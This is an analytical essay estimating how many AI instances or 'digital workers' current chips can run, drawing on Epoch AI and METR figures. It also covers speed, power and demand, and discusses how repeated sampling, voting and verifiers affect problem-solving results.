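In October 2025, when OpenAI's main model was GPT-5, Epoch AI estimated how many human-equivalent "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens OpenAI generated in a day, using two methods.

Epoch used OpenAI's hardware to estimate how many tokens it could produce per day. Based on press reports, Epoch thought OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips and used around 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. At one-byte precision, these chips could do about 8 × 10²⁵ operations per day if they were never idle. Epoch assumed they achieve 5% to 30% of that, and settled on around 10²⁵ operations per day. It guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion weights for each token. At two operations per weight, each token takes 100 to 600 billion operations, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion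 tokens per day.

The other estimate starts from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier, and Epoch projected about 4 billion by September. If each message has 4,000 tokens, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch assumed that OpenAI's API, which serves other companies' software, adds another 25%, for a total of 20 trillion.

Epoch combined the two and got a median of 19 trillion tokens per day. As a check, it mentions that Google's models processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion per day. This is weaker support than it seems, because "processed" may include input tokens, and DeepSeek's service handled 3.6 input tokens for every output token.

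Dividing OpenAI's daily total by one person's daily amount gives the number of workers. Epoch made the comparisons by words, tasks and brain operations, and the typist's 10 bits per second gives one more:

| Conversion | One person's day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Bits, expert typist | 288,000 bits, or 72,000 tokens | about 260 million |
| Words thought | 240,000 tokens | about 80 million |
| Tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
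| Brain operations | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations | about 100,000 |

The figure for brain operations assumes a brain that works 24 hours a day, while the other rows assume an eight-hour day, so they aren't quite comparable. With an eight-hour day, the figure rises to about 350,000 workers. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second gives anywhere from 35 million workers down to 3,500, so the figure doesn't really contradict the estimate from tasks.

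Epoch AI combined the word-based and task-based conversions and left out the brain-based one. Its median estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It describes the brain-based figure as about 500 times smaller than its own, but 7 million is only 70 times the brain-based figure of 100,000. The median is well inside the task-based range and far below the word-based figure of 80 million. This seems right, since only the task-based conversion measures completed work.

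The top of the interval is 750 times the bottom, so the 7 million figure is best quoted with the interval. At the low end, OpenAI could deploy fewer workers than the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million, and at the high end it could deploy about 140 times as many as that employer has.

### Why the count covers only some tasks

Epoch's estimate applies to tasks that AI systems can already do. It doesn't mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees, because most jobs include some tasks that current models fail at no matter how many tokens they use.

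A formula that METR takes from other researchers makes the reason clear. If one attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, the expected cost of a success is

v = C / R.

Suppose an attempt takes 500,000 tokens. If every attempt succeeds, a success takes 500,000 tokens, and if half of them do, it takes a million on average. As the success rate R approaches zero, the number of tokens needed per success grows without limit. If the model never completes a task, tokens can't be converted into completed tasks at all, and adding chips doesn't change that.

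This affects even the kind of work the conversion was built on. METR reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A team that gave it all of these tasks would get some finished work, some that needed several attempts, and some that a person would still have to do. The formula also assumes that somebody can tell which attempts succeeded.

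The people in METR's tests generally saw the task for the first time, like a new employee or a freelancer. Much office work depends on earlier conversations and on knowing how a particular firm does things. An employee with this knowledge may need much less than an hour for a task that took people in the tests an hour, so one "human hour" may equal less than an hour of an experienced employee's work.

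### How long an hour's work takes an instance

The conversion by tasks also gives the speed of one instance. At 35 tokens per second,

100,000 tokens / 35 ≈ 2,860 seconds, or 48 minutes
1,000,000 tokens / 35 ≈ 28,600 seconds, or 8 hours.

If the model writes all of these tokens itself, one after another, it needs between 48 minutes and eight hours for a job that takes a person one hour. An instance therefore works at between 1/8 and 1.25 times a person's speed, even though it matches 14 expert typists when measured in bits and thinks four times as fast as a person when measured in words. Waiting for tests and web pages would slow it further.

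A faster model would finish the same job sooner if it used no more tokens. At 97 tokens per second, Claude Opus 5.5 would take between 17 minutes and nearly three hours.

Epoch AI acknowledges that it left out how fast the AI systems run, but its figures allow a rough estimate. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens per day are about 220 million per second, enough for 6.3 million instances running day and night at 35 tokens per second. Seven million digital workers each do an eight-hour day, so an instance running for 24 hours does, on average, slightly more than one person's working day. If the median is right, OpenAI's advantage in 2025 came entirely from the number of instances and their ability to run around the clock.

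All of this assumes that the 100,000 to 1 million tokens are output, as Epoch AI does when it calculates the cost. At $10 per million output tokens, an hour's work by GPT-5 costs $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. But token counts for agents often include input, which can be much larger than output.

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps. In each step it writes 500 tokens and gets 1,500 back from a tool, so its text grows by 2,000 tokens per step. If it starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions, it reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 80,000 at the last. In total it reads 1.64 million tokens and writes 20,000. If a log adds these together, the total is 1.66 million tokens, which would take 13 hours to write at 35 tokens per second. At that speed, the agent spends under ten minutes writing its 20,000 tokens, and the server can reuse most of the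 input from its cache.

METR's counts for a later model probably do include input. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, though the benefit was modest beyond 5 million. Even at 100 tokens per second, a single instance would need nearly four days to write 32 million. METR also explains that tokens per step rose because OpenAI's interface no longer let its software ask for several versions of a step in one request. Separate requests wouldn't change how much the model writes, but each one has to include the earlier text again, so the increase makes sense if METR counts input. METR warns that differences in software make token totals misleading for comparing models.

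If only a tenth of GPT-5's tokens were output, an hour's work would take about 5 to 48 minutes of writing. Epoch's task-based estimate of the number of digital workers would also change. It divides the tokens that OpenAI's models generate by the tokens used per task, so both figures should include only generated tokens. With a tenth as many tokens per task, the estimate would rise from 2.4–24 million workers to 24–240 million.

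Direct timing would show how fast agents are compared with people, but there is little of it. METR says that agents are typically "several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully". It doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with the company that runs the model and how the tester sets up the agent. METR attributes the speed mainly to agents taking fewer steps. They often write a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly, and they have to look up less. Many also write code faster than people.

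This is better evidence than dividing tokens by speed, and it makes the eight-hour figure look far too pessimistic for the tasks that agents complete. But "several times" is still well below the 14 from the bit count, and it leaves out failed attempts. METR also thinks its human times are probably longer than professionals who know the project would need, so the agents' lead over them would be smaller.

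## How many instances can run at the same time

If one agent is only several times faster than a person, most of an AI system's advantage has to come from the number of instances running at once. That number can grow quickly, because a developer doesn't have to train each instance separately.

### Train once, deploy many

An AI developer trains a model once and can then load its weights onto as many chips as it can get, a property Epoch AI calls "train once, deploy many". By contrast, a country that needs a thousand more doctors has to train a thousand people for years. Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, but running one copy takes a few dozen. A cluster of 24,000 chips could therefore hold a thousand copies of the weights at 24 chips each.

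*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024) gives an example. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 24,000 chips. The essay assumes that one chip can write 2,000 tokens per second in total and that each instance needs 40, so the training cluster could run

24,000 × 2,000 / 40 = 1.2 million instances.

The assumed 2,000 tokens per second is optimistic. Erdil's assumptions for the same model give about 1,060 tokens per second per chip, which would allow 640,000 instances. Long texts would reduce that number further.

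The number is still very large, and the reason is how much text a model needs for training. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model on one, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the weights. If a cluster trained a model on D tokens in t seconds, it can later run the model on

3D / t tokens per second.

*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023) derives this result for developers who use about 20 training tokens per weight, a ratio researchers had found efficient. In its main example, a developer uses a quarter of the world's AI chips for a year, which is enough to train a model with about 11 trillion weights. The same chips could then process more than 22 million tokens per second, running about 450,000 instances at 50 tokens per second each.

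By this formula, the chips used to train a larger model can run more instances of it. Doubling the number of weights doubles both the arithmetic for each token and the amount of training text, so training takes four times as much arithmetic. A developer who wants to finish in the same time needs four times as many chips, and those chips can run twice as many instances of the larger model as the original chips could run of the smaller one.

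Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per weight. For a given model and training time, that allows ten times as many instances as the older ratio of about 20 tokens per weight. But the formula counts only arithmetic, and the speed at which a chip can generate text for users is often limited by how fast it can read data from memory. Developers also keep training new models, so only some of their chips are free to run finished ones.

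Epoch AI argues that this property also gives developers increasing returns to scale. If T is the computing power spent on training and I the computing power spent on running the model, output is proportional to

I × T^c,

where c measures how well extra training can replace extra computing when the model runs. Epoch's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. A developer who doubles both T and I would then get four times the output, from twice as many instances that are each twice as productive.

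This can't continue forever, because extra training can replace only some of the computation needed to run a model, and Epoch expects this tradeoff to hold over a few factors of ten at most. The formula also assumes that twice as many instances do twice as much work, which is reasonable for translating a thousand letters but not for writing one long proof.

Developers can also copy an improvement to every instance, whereas a surgeon can't copy a skill into a colleague's brain. In the discussion of *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, one reader imagined millions of instances sending difficult cases to a central group of chips, where the model would keep training and from which updated weights would be sent back. Another reader objected that training a model on one task often makes it worse at others. Developers can reduce this problem by mixing examples from many tasks, but a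 specialised model may still do better in its own field.

### Earlier forecasts

In the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky supposed that around 2036 somebody would develop a model that could do more or less anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Using Ajeya Cotra's report on how much computing power such a model might need, he estimated that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

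*Counting AGIs* describes how Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the same reasoning to GPT-4. Davidson assumed that OpenAI had used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4 over 115 days, which is about 3 × 10¹⁸ per second. He estimated that generating one token takes 10¹² operations, so the same chips could generate 3 million tokens per second, or run 300,000 instances at 10 tokens per second each. He also expected each new generation to have ten times as many weights and ten times as much training text. The chips that trained GPT-5 could then run 3 million instances of it, and those that trained GPT-6 could run 30 million.

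In 2023, Steinhardt estimated that the developer of a leading model in 2030 could use it to do 1.8 million years of human work in about 2.4 months, with a range of 0.4 million to 10 million years. The central estimate is equivalent to 9 million people working at once.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) expected companies to run many millions of human-level systems, perhaps the equivalent of 100 million people, and soon afterwards to run them at ten times human speed or more. He assumed that the price per token of the best models would stay roughly constant as they improved, because better software would offset the cost of larger models. That assumption has held up fairly well. OpenAI's price per million output tokens rose from $10 for GPT-5 to $30 for GPT-5.5, which is still in the same general range.

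Capacity has grown faster than Davidson and Steinhardt expected. In late 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model, OpenAI was generating about 220 million tokens per second. At Davidson's 10 tokens per second for each instance, that is 22 million instances, seven times his forecast. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, GPT-5 probably uses far fewer weights for each token than the roughly 5 trillion his forecast implied it would have. OpenAI therefore reached this total with a model that took less computation to run than he expected, and with chips set aside for users. Epoch's estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI in 2025 is already close to Steinhardt's 9 million for 2030, although Epoch's interval is so wide that the two could be close by chance.

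Data centres have also grown much larger since the original estimate of 300,000 instances. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete about 70 GPT-4-scale training runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. By Davidson's reasoning, the site could run about 20 million instances of GPT-4. Lee expected another data centre, Colossus 2, to more than double the Atlanta site's capacity by the end of 2026.

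Karnofsky's and Aschenbrenner's forecasts were about systems that could do a remote worker's whole job. The number of instances has already reached what they forecast, but today's instances still fail at many of the tasks in such jobs, so neither forecast has come true yet.

Counting only the chips that trained a model may also underestimate how many copies can run. *Counting AGIs*, by Connor A. Stewart Hunter and Will Taylor, uses this method. In the discussion of the essay, a reader argued that a company with a model able to do any remote job could outbid everyone else for rented chips, so such models would soon be running on most of the world's supply. Hunter and Taylor replied that long-term contracts tie up some of those chips and that nobody knows how fast the company could get the rest. Their method is therefore better suited to the first months after such a model appears than to later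 years.

### What the world's newest chips could produce

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they did nothing except run Kimi K2.6. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these chips, which belong to its Blackwell generation, enough for 48,000 racks of 72. They provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Dividing Epoch's totals by 35 tokens per second gives the number of instances:

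| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Instances at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

The 570 million figure is probably too high for real racks. Each rack would have to run more than 11,000 instances, while SemiAnalysis's tests support about 700 to 3,000. At those rates, 48,000 racks could run 34 million to 144 million instances with short inputs. The 14 million figure may be too low for agents, which can reuse most of their input from the cache.

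The best models would also need more computing power than Kimi K2.6, which is roughly as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, and Epoch guesses that this is close to what the model costs to run. If about half of GPT-5.5's $30 price is profit, as Epoch also guesses, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run, and the same racks could support about a quarter as many instances. Including the 60% of computing power that Epoch left out would raise the number of instances again, although companies need some of that power for training.

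Epoch expects this capacity to grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year as companies install more and better chips. At that rate, if the figure of 570 million for the end of 2025 is right, the number of possible instances with short inputs would pass the world's population in early 2028. With 128,000-token inputs, it would do so in about 2031.

Demand seems to be growing faster. The number of tokens that all providers process has been growing about tenfold a year, which Epoch uses as a rough guide to demand. Epoch also estimates what would happen if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If they had 25 input tokens for each output token, the average employee received about a million output tokens a day, which is what one instance writes in eight hours at 35 tokens per second.

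Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. That would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, along with the input tokens they require, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. About 14 million engineers worldwide use AI every day, and Epoch concludes that at these rates they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

The upper figure is hard to believe because it depends on all 14 million engineers spending Apple's maximum allowance on a cheap model. The same money would buy about 800 million tokens per second with Opus 4.7.

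If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply rises about 2.9-fold each year. Supply for 25,000-token requests, which are typical of coding, was 6 billion tokens per second. Demand would overtake it in less than five months if it started at 4 billion tokens per second, or in more than three years if it started at 200 million. Epoch thinks a shortage is near, especially for agents that work with long texts. It expects the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which are improving quickly.

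### How much AI systems process now

Google announced in May 2026 that it was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 1.2 billion per second. Epoch AI thinks that total very likely includes input as well as output. If there are eight input tokens for every output token, Google's models generate about 130 million tokens per second.

Exponential View, a technology newsletter, estimates that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. At the same ratio of eight input tokens to one output token, AI systems would be writing about 560 million tokens per second. If each instance writes 35 tokens per second, 16 million instances would be writing at any moment. DeepSeek reported only 3.6 input tokens for each output token, and at that ratio the number would be 31 million. Many of Google's requests probably go to small, fast models, which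 would lower the number, since fewer fast instances are needed to write the same number of tokens.

Google's most recent figure covers only the models that developers and companies use through its API. These models processed about 22 billion tokens per minute in July 2026, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the previous year. A trillion tokens a year is about 32,000 per second. If a ninth of those tokens are output, they would keep about 100 instances writing continuously.

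These figures also give reason to doubt tenfold growth. Google's total rose from 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025 to 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, a rate of about fourfold a year. API traffic would grow about 3.6-fold in a year if it kept increasing at the same rate. Both rates are close to Epoch's estimate of how fast supply is growing. This might be because Google is short of computing power, as Pichai says, so its volumes may be limited by how much it can serve rather than by how much customers want.

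A more basic weakness of token counts is that they measure how much computing the servers do, not how much use anyone gets from it. Google writes summaries for many searches, and each one adds to the total even if the searcher ignores it. The count also rises when a model reasons for longer before giving the same answer, or when an agent rereads its instructions at every step, like the one that processed 1.66 million tokens to write 20,000. A company can serve its customers better with fewer tokens if its model learns to solve problems more directly.

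The totals also combine tokens from very different models. A token from a small model that summarises search results takes far less computation than one from GPT-5.5, and nobody outside the companies knows what share of the tokens comes from each model. Growth in tokens could therefore come mostly from small models doing simple work.

Counting agents avoids some of these problems. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. Meta's 60 trillion tokens a month would be equivalent to about 25,000 instances writing around the clock, if one in 26 tokens were output. An agent can count as running while it waits for a test or a web page, so Anthropic's 30,000 agents may have written much less than 30,000 instances writing continuously would.

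A fleet of this size needs little hardware. If each agent ran Kimi K2.6 with 128,000 tokens of text, a rack could hold about 1,000 agents with perfect cache reuse, or about 290 with none. The fleet would then need between 30 and 100 racks, at most about 0.2% of the 48,000. A larger model might need several times as many racks, but still only a small part of the world's supply.

### Compared with everything people say

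Psychologists had students wear small recorders and found that the students spoke about 16,000 words a day on average, though some spoke many times more than others. An average day's speech is roughly 21,000 tokens, which an instance writing 35 tokens per second produces in ten minutes.

If all 8.2 billion people talked as much as those students, humanity would speak about 130 trillion words a day, or 2 billion tokens per second. This estimate is probably somewhat high, since it includes babies and people who live alone.

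AI systems process 5 billion tokens per second, two and a half times as many as people speak, but most of these are input. It is fairer to compare speech with what the models write, which is between 560 million and 1.1 billion tokens per second, depending on the ratio of input to output. That is between a quarter and a half as much language as people speak. At fourfold growth a year, AI systems would catch up within a year of Exponential View's estimate.

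Even this comparison favours AI, because a model's output includes its hidden reasoning, while speech leaves out what people think but don't say. The earlier estimate of inner speech, 76,000 tokens per person per day, comes to about 7 billion tokens per second for the whole world, which is 6 to 13 times what AI systems write.

Epoch estimates that the newest chips could produce 20 billion tokens per second when inputs are short, far more than current output. That would be ten times as much as everyone on earth says aloud, and nearly three times as much as their inner speech. With 128,000-token inputs, the same chips would produce only a quarter as much as people say aloud.

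### Power

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, as much as 6,000 brains, but it divides that power among all its instances. With Kimi K2.6, each one's share is:

| Input per request | Instances per rack | Watts per instance |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens, Epoch's estimate | 11,400 | 11 |
| 8,000 tokens, upper end of the measurements | 3,000 | 40 |
| 25,000 tokens | 3,400 | 35 |
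| 128,000 tokens, with perfect cache reuse | 1,000 | 120 |
| 128,000 tokens, with no reuse | 290 | 410 |

An instance with a short text therefore uses between half and twice as much power as a brain, and an agent with a long text uses 6 to 20 times as much. Cooling the data centre or running a larger model would raise these figures. But a brain can't work without the rest of the body, and a resting person uses about 100 watts in total, close to the power used by an agent that reuses its cache well.

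All 48,000 racks would draw about 5.8 gigawatts, while the world's human brains use about 164 gigawatts. A person's brain uses nearly as much power asleep as awake, but when an instance is idle, an operator can give its share of the rack to another instance.

The energy a job uses depends on how long it takes. A brain uses 20 watt-hours on a job that takes an hour. An agent that draws 120 watts and finishes the same job in 20 minutes uses 40 watt-hours. If the agent took eight hours, the slowest case worked out earlier, it would use about 950 watt-hours, nearly 50 times as much as the brain.

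## Many separate attempts at the same problem

The simplest way to use many instances on one hard problem is to give each the same question, let them work separately and pick one of the answers. Nobody has to plan how to divide the work. Instances with identical weights still give different answers, because the server normally picks each token at random, favouring those to which the model assigns a higher probability. A different word early in the reasoning can lead to a different method and result.

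### Coverage

Suppose that a model has a probability p of solving a certain problem in one attempt, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 2% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.133, or about 87%. *Coverage* is the share of problems in a set for which at least one of the k attempts is correct. How much extra attempts help depends heavily on p:

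| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most benchmarks mix problems from all these rows, so putting the average success rate into the formula gives far too high an answer. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, for example, GPT-5 Pro tried 48 very hard mathematics problems twice and solved six each time. With the same one-in-eight chance on every problem, it should have solved about 11 different problems across the two runs. It solved eight, four of them in both runs.

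In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out how this mixture affects coverage. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts leave 10% of the problems unsolved, and 99 attempts leave 1%. On a single problem with p = 50%, nine attempts would leave only a 0.2% chance of failure.

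When k is large, the unsolved share often falls roughly as a·k^(−b), where a and b are constants. The more problems there are with p close to zero, the smaller b is. If b were 0.3, halving the unsolved share would take ten times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on a family of small models and 128 competition mathematics problems. The chance of failing each problem fell exponentially with more attempts, but the average failure rate over all the problems fell much more slowly.

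### Ten thousand attempts

Their data came from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, who had let models try the same problems up to 10,000 times. The title refers to the old idea that a monkey typing at random for long enough would produce any given text. A few of their results appear below, with a last column that puts the single-attempt rate into the formula as if all the problems were equally hard:

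| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts | If all problems were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, fixing real software bugs | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) | over 99.9% |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) | 86% |
| Pythia-160M, competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) | over 99.9% |
| Pythia, all eight sizes, programming contests | 0% | 0% (10,000) | 0% |

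With 250 attempts per bug, a much weaker model fixed more bugs than the best system of the time, which fixed 43% in one attempt. Repetition could also save money. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

But coverage was far below what it would have been if all the problems were equally hard, and for the Pythia models on programming contests it stayed at zero. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included too little code. Some of the 57% in mathematics is probably luck, because many answers in that benchmark are small whole numbers, and a model that guesses 10,000 times will get some of them right.

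### Picking the right answer

Coverage counts a problem as solved if a correct answer is anywhere in the pile. To use that answer, somebody has to find it.

The method that takes the least extra computation is *majority voting*, which picks the most common answer. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when this helps. If each of 101 independent voters has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the correct one only has to get more votes than any single wrong one. If 30% of a model's attempts give the correct answer and 40% give the same wrong answer, adding attempts makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong one.

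Voting therefore doesn't help find the rare correct answers that make coverage grow. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B competition mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They tried choosing answers by voting, with a *reward model* (a model trained to score answers), and with a combination of the two. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

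A *verifier* examines each answer by itself, so it can accept one that only a single attempt found, but it has to be very reliable. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 attempts are correct, and that the verifier accepts all 10 and 5% of the 990 wrong ones. It then accepts about 50 wrong answers, so only about one in six accepted answers is correct. Making 100,000 attempts wouldn't improve those odds, because wrong answers would increase in the same proportion as correct ones.

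A proof checker avoids the problem almost completely. Software tests reduce it, but they have faults of their own. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the bugs in the software benchmark they used had tests that could give different results on the same code. Of 122 contest problems they examined, 35 had tests that rejected some correct programs. For each bug in the software benchmark, a programmer had also already written a fix and supplied tests for it, whereas someone facing a new bug in ordinary work often has no such test.

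When no checker exists, developers often use another language model as the judge, and it may make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues used models to grade one another and compared the grades with the true answers. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given.

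Having a model judge each attempt several times helps it choose among them, but it can still miss correct ones. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a model both to write programs for contest problems and to judge whether a program was correct. With eight attempts per problem and one verdict on each, it solved about 43% of the problems. With eight verdicts on each, it solved 48%. Always choosing a correct attempt when there was one would have given 54%.

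A similar gap appears in olympiad mathematics. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes an entry in a competition that set 50 problems and allowed a single H100 chip and five hours. The system made eight attempts at each problem with an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, and chose an answer by vote. It solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs, and 42 in the best run. According to the organisers, a system that always picked the correct answer when it appeared among 20 attempts would solve about 45.5 problems, and with 100 attempts about 49. Nitarach attributes the shortfall to voting, but part of it must come from comparing eight attempts with 20.

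Nitarach also found that, on fixed hardware, a smaller model solved 31 problems with eight attempts each but only 26 with 32 attempts each, because each attempt got less time and its chance of success fell from 61% to 52%. The coverage formula assumes that p stays the same as k grows, which is true only if the extra attempts get more chips or more time.

### Many attempts or one longer one

The same tokens could instead go to a single instance that keeps working on its answer. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 456 hard contest problems. In the sequential version, the model wrote a program and then gave eight verdicts on it. If any verdict was negative, the model read one of the objections and revised the program, for up to 16 rounds. In the parallel version, it wrote up to 16 programs separately and submitted the one with the most favourable verdicts. They also ran 16 of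 the sequential processes side by side:

| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60,000 | 34% |
| Separate attempts | 160,000 | 45% |
| Repeated revision | 160,000 | 49% |
| Repeated revision | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 separate attempts, each with revision | 7.6 million | 61% |

For comparison, GPT-5 with its high reasoning setting solved about 46%. Each doubling of the token budget between 60,000 and 160,000 added about 11 percentage points with revision and 8 with separate attempts. Revision stopped helping at around half a million tokens. Adding separate attempts then raised the result by only about 1.5 points per doubling.

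The last row uses 127 times as many tokens as a single attempt, so a company working this way could handle less than a hundredth as many problems with the same chips. The main advantage of this approach is speed. At 80 tokens per second, one instance would need 26 hours to write 7.6 million tokens, while 16 instances sharing them equally would need about an hour and 40 minutes.

*The Sequential Edge* (2025) also found that revising one answer worked better than voting. On graduate-level science questions, revision scored 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points higher when both methods had the same budget, between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens. These budgets are small, and splitting one among several attempts may leave each with too few tokens to finish its reasoning.

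Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*. They had models answer mathematics and programming questions several times, either separately or in a sequence where the model could see its earlier answers. Separate attempts did better, even when the answer from the sequence was chosen by vote. Longer inputs didn't explain the gap, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left accuracy about the same.

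The more likely cause was that the models stuck to their earlier answers. On one question, where the correct answer was 735, a model gave 147 as its seventh answer and repeated nearly the same reasoning to reach 147 again. One model that could see all its previous programs eventually reasoned for fewer than 2,000 tokens before writing the next one.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Gu and colleagues compared equal numbers of answers, but the models spent fewer tokens on later answers in a sequence, so the sequential method got less computation. Zhang and colleagues trained their model to find and repair faults in its programs, while Gu and colleagues relied on prompts such as "Please re-answer." Revision probably makes better use of tokens when the model gets useful criticism and can act on it. Otherwise, a fresh attempt at least has a chance of trying a different approach.

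Some systems combine the two by passing on summaries of what separate attempts found. *PaCoRe* (2026) reports that a model with eight billion weights used this method, with about two million tokens, to score 94.5% on a mathematics tournament, slightly more than GPT-5's 93.2%.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and many are still open. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 of them, which Bloom, a mathematician, chose from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This makes it easy to pick out a correct answer from many attempts, so the result depends almost entirely on coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves.

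Five models each made one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and the other four models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup. Over all attempts, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
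|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. The original run cost about $10,000 per solved problem, while the additional attempts cost more than $60,000 for each of the three further solutions. The successful attempts themselves cost less than $5,000 in total.

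The increase from two solved problems to five is also weak evidence that repeated attempts help. Every success on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so none would have fit within the original limit, however many times Astra had tried. The larger budgets may have mattered more than the number of attempts.

Astra made 172 attempts at the remaining problems without solving any. With a 2% chance of success each time, it would fail that many times in a row only about 3% of the time, so its average chance was probably lower. A chance of 0.5% would fit the results well. In that case, 100 attempts at each problem would solve about 40% of them, or roughly 25, and would cost about $7 million at the average cost so far. The results fit equally well with a chance of zero on most of the problems, in which case the same $7 million of attempts would solve almost none of them.

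The test is harder than ordinary mathematics because the proofs must be written in Lean. An OpenAI model's proof settling another Erdős problem was 18 pages long in English, and a later version in Lean was 1.2 million lines long. Some failed attempts in the test may have contained a good idea that the model couldn't formalise within its budget.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of these solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. So some other person or system could solve at least a dozen of the problems that Astra had failed to solve in Epoch's tests. Changing the model or the method can raise p on a problem where repeating the same attempt would be hopeless.

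### Shared mistakes

When a thousand people reach the same conclusion separately, their agreement is usually good evidence for it. A thousand instances of one model have the same weights, so they share gaps in knowledge and habits of reasoning. Their agreement reliably shows the model's usual answer, which may be wrong.

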